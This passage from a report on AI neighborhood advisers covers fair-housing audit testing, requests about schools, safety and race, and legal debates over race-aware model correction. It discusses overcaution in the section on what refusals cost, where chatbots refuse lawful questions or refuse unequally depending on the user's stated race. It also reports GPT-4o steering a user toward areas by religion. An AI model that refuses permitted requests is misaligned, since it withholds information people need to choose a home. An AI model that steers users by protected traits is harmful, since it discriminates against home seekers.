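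Before releasing each version of the adviser, and again after any update, a company could test it with matched requests that differ only in the user's stated race, name or dialect, changing one at a time. It would send each request many times for every city the adviser covers, compare the areas suggested and count how often the adviser refused to answer.

A test with too few repetitions can miss a real gap. Suppose the average Black share of the suggested areas varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 answers for each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 6 points, so the company could easily miss a gap of 4 points, the size found among human agents. With 200 answers for each group, the margin falls to about 2 points. Invented users make it practical to collect that many answers, but they can test only the same-answer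 rule, because equal exposure depends on the budgets and histories of real users.

### Requests about safety, schools and neighbors

Users often ask about neighborhoods with a "good school" or in a "safe area." Akinwumi warns that these terms can act as proxies for protected traits, because the model has to interpret them. An adviser can refuse to answer, give neutral data or ask the user for more specific criteria.

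| Request | Refusing | Giving neutral data | Asking for criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Avoids labeling areas, but withholds information that may matter to the user | The same crime figures for every area, with their date and limits | Burglary, violence, traffic or street lighting? |
| "Good schools" | Leaves parents to rely on reputation | Test scores along with students' yearly progress | Which grades, programs or services? |
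| "People like me" | Avoids guessing, but may end the search | Difficult without assuming who the user is | Which activities, places of worship, languages or shops? |
| The racial make-up of an area | Avoids using race to recommend areas, but withholds public facts | A census figure, or directions to the Census Bureau's website | Seldom useful, since the question is already specific |

When a user asks about safety or schools, giving neutral data and then asking about the user's criteria is usually better than refusing to answer. The data should come from the same source for every user and every area, and the adviser should not add its own opinion about which places are good. This approach fits both Trainor's letter and the National Association of Realtors' advice to agents. School scores are still linked to race, but including students' progress makes the comparison depend less on who attends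 each school.

When a user asks for a neighborhood with "people like me," the adviser should ask what they mean, because an immediate answer would require a guess about the user. They may mean other parents of small children, people who speak Portuguese or people of the same race. Zillow's labeling guidelines generally allow requests for amenities such as a nearby place of worship or homes with an ethnic design, but not a preference for the people who live in an area. The two can be hard to separate, since a search for homes near a Korean church may lead to Korean neighborhoods. The adviser would be steering if it added the church because of the user's surname instead of leaving that choice to the user.

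Direct questions about race are the most disputed. Home seekers may have good reasons to ask, such as not wanting their child to be the only Black student in a class. The Fair Housing Act restricts housing providers but does not stop home seekers from considering such facts themselves. Zillow still takes the cautious approach and blocks requests for "predominantly Hispanic areas." In its 2024 account, it compared the chatbot to a licensed agent, who should decline such a question and tell the client to do independent research.

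It is reasonable to distinguish facts from recommendations. Reporting a census figure for an area the user has named does not in itself encourage or discourage a move, but ranking areas by race or mentioning race unprompted does. A company that wants to limit its legal risk could refer users to the Census Bureau for the figure and still help with the rest of the search.

### What refusing costs

Unnecessary refusals withhold information that can affect where people live. In the GoSection8 trial, families who saw school ratings moved to areas with higher-scoring schools. An adviser that refused to discuss schools would deny similar families that help, while wealthier users could more easily get it from friends or an agent.

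Refusals meant as a safeguard can also treat people unequally. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about good schools when the user's race is unknown but refuse when the user mentions being Black.

Training a model to answer the lawful part of a request is a better approach. In *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot*, Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model to explain the fair housing problem in a request, then give a neutral answer or refer the user to a specialist. It refused outright only when the user was abusive. On requests that raised fair housing problems, language models acting as judges rated its answers better than GPT-4o's in 48% of cases and worse in 7%, with the rest tied. On ordinary questions from first-time buyers, they rated its answers better in 13% of cases and worse in 39%. Part of that gap probably reflects GPT-4o's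 much greater general ability, so it does not measure the effect of the safeguards alone.

A compliant answer can still be poor. A Christian user asked for neighborhoods in Irvine, California, that had beach access and suited the user's religious beliefs. GPT-4o suggested areas partly for their churches and Christian community. The new model said it could not recommend areas by religion and offered places near the beach, but it named Laguna Niguel and Newport Beach, which are separate cities. A better answer would have stayed within Irvine and asked whether the user wanted to live near a particular church.

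### Measuring race without using it in recommendations

A company has to know or estimate its users' race to measure a racial gap in exposure. But once the company has that information, someone may use it to change what individual users see.

Mortgage lenders already face this problem. As Bowen and colleagues note, they collect data on protected traits for later analysis but may not use it to decide on loans. A listing site or chatbot company could similarly separate analysis from decisions. An audit team would hold volunteered or estimated race data and give the engineers only group totals for each version of the adviser. The engineers would then choose a version, which would never receive anyone's race. Black and colleagues also recommend using demographic data only for the purpose for which it was collected.

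### Two legal views of race-aware correction

Legal scholars disagree about whether a company that uses race data to correct a model is itself discriminating. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many corrections are not discrimination, because there is no single correct model and so nobody is entitled to the result a particular version would have given them. In her view, fixing unrepresentative data or redefining what a model predicts removes an unfair obstacle for everyone, even if the company acted because it had noticed a racial gap.

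Black and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. The Court objected to giving individual applicants an advantage because of their race, whereas a developer who compares the overall racial effects of two models makes no decision about any individual. Black and colleagues add that the constitutional rule does not apply directly to private companies. This protects companies less than it may seem, because Harvard is private too, and the Court applied the same standard to it through Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. The Fair Housing Act also protects white home seekers from disparate treatment, whether or not a company receives federal money.

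Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang start from the opposite assumption in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They argue that the leading technical methods amount to adjusting scores by race, much like the admissions point system the Supreme Court rejected in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Courts would probably treat these methods as affirmative action and apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Ho and Xiang sought a legal basis for such corrections, but opponents can also use their reasoning. HUD's claim that disparate-impact liability encourages racial balancing rests on a similar concern.

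Even a race-neutral change could face a legal challenge if the company made it for its racial effect. Deborah Hellman writes in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* that constitutional law is inconsistent on this point. In some decisions, courts tell institutions to try neutral methods before considering race, which implies that these methods are lawful. In others, courts treat a neutral policy as intentional discrimination if the government adopted it to harm a racial group.

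These arguments suggest a rough order of legal risk:

- Testing with invented users carries the least risk, because it does not change what any real person sees.
- Removing an input for everyone, or choosing between equally useful models on the basis of group totals, is also fairly safe under Kim's view. A strict opponent of race-conscious decisions could still object to the motive.
- Training a model to equalize results between groups is less certain, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race. Black and colleagues accept that it may raise legal concerns.
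- Using a person's known or estimated race to choose that person's list carries the most risk. Kim considers some uses of race at this stage a gray area and thinks there are strong arguments for allowing them, but they are the closest to ordinary disparate treatment.

Meta's controller falls between the last two because it used estimated race to measure an ad's audience but not to pick out individual users. The case settled, so no court ruled on whether that design was lawful, and no court appears to have decided the question for a neighborhood adviser either.
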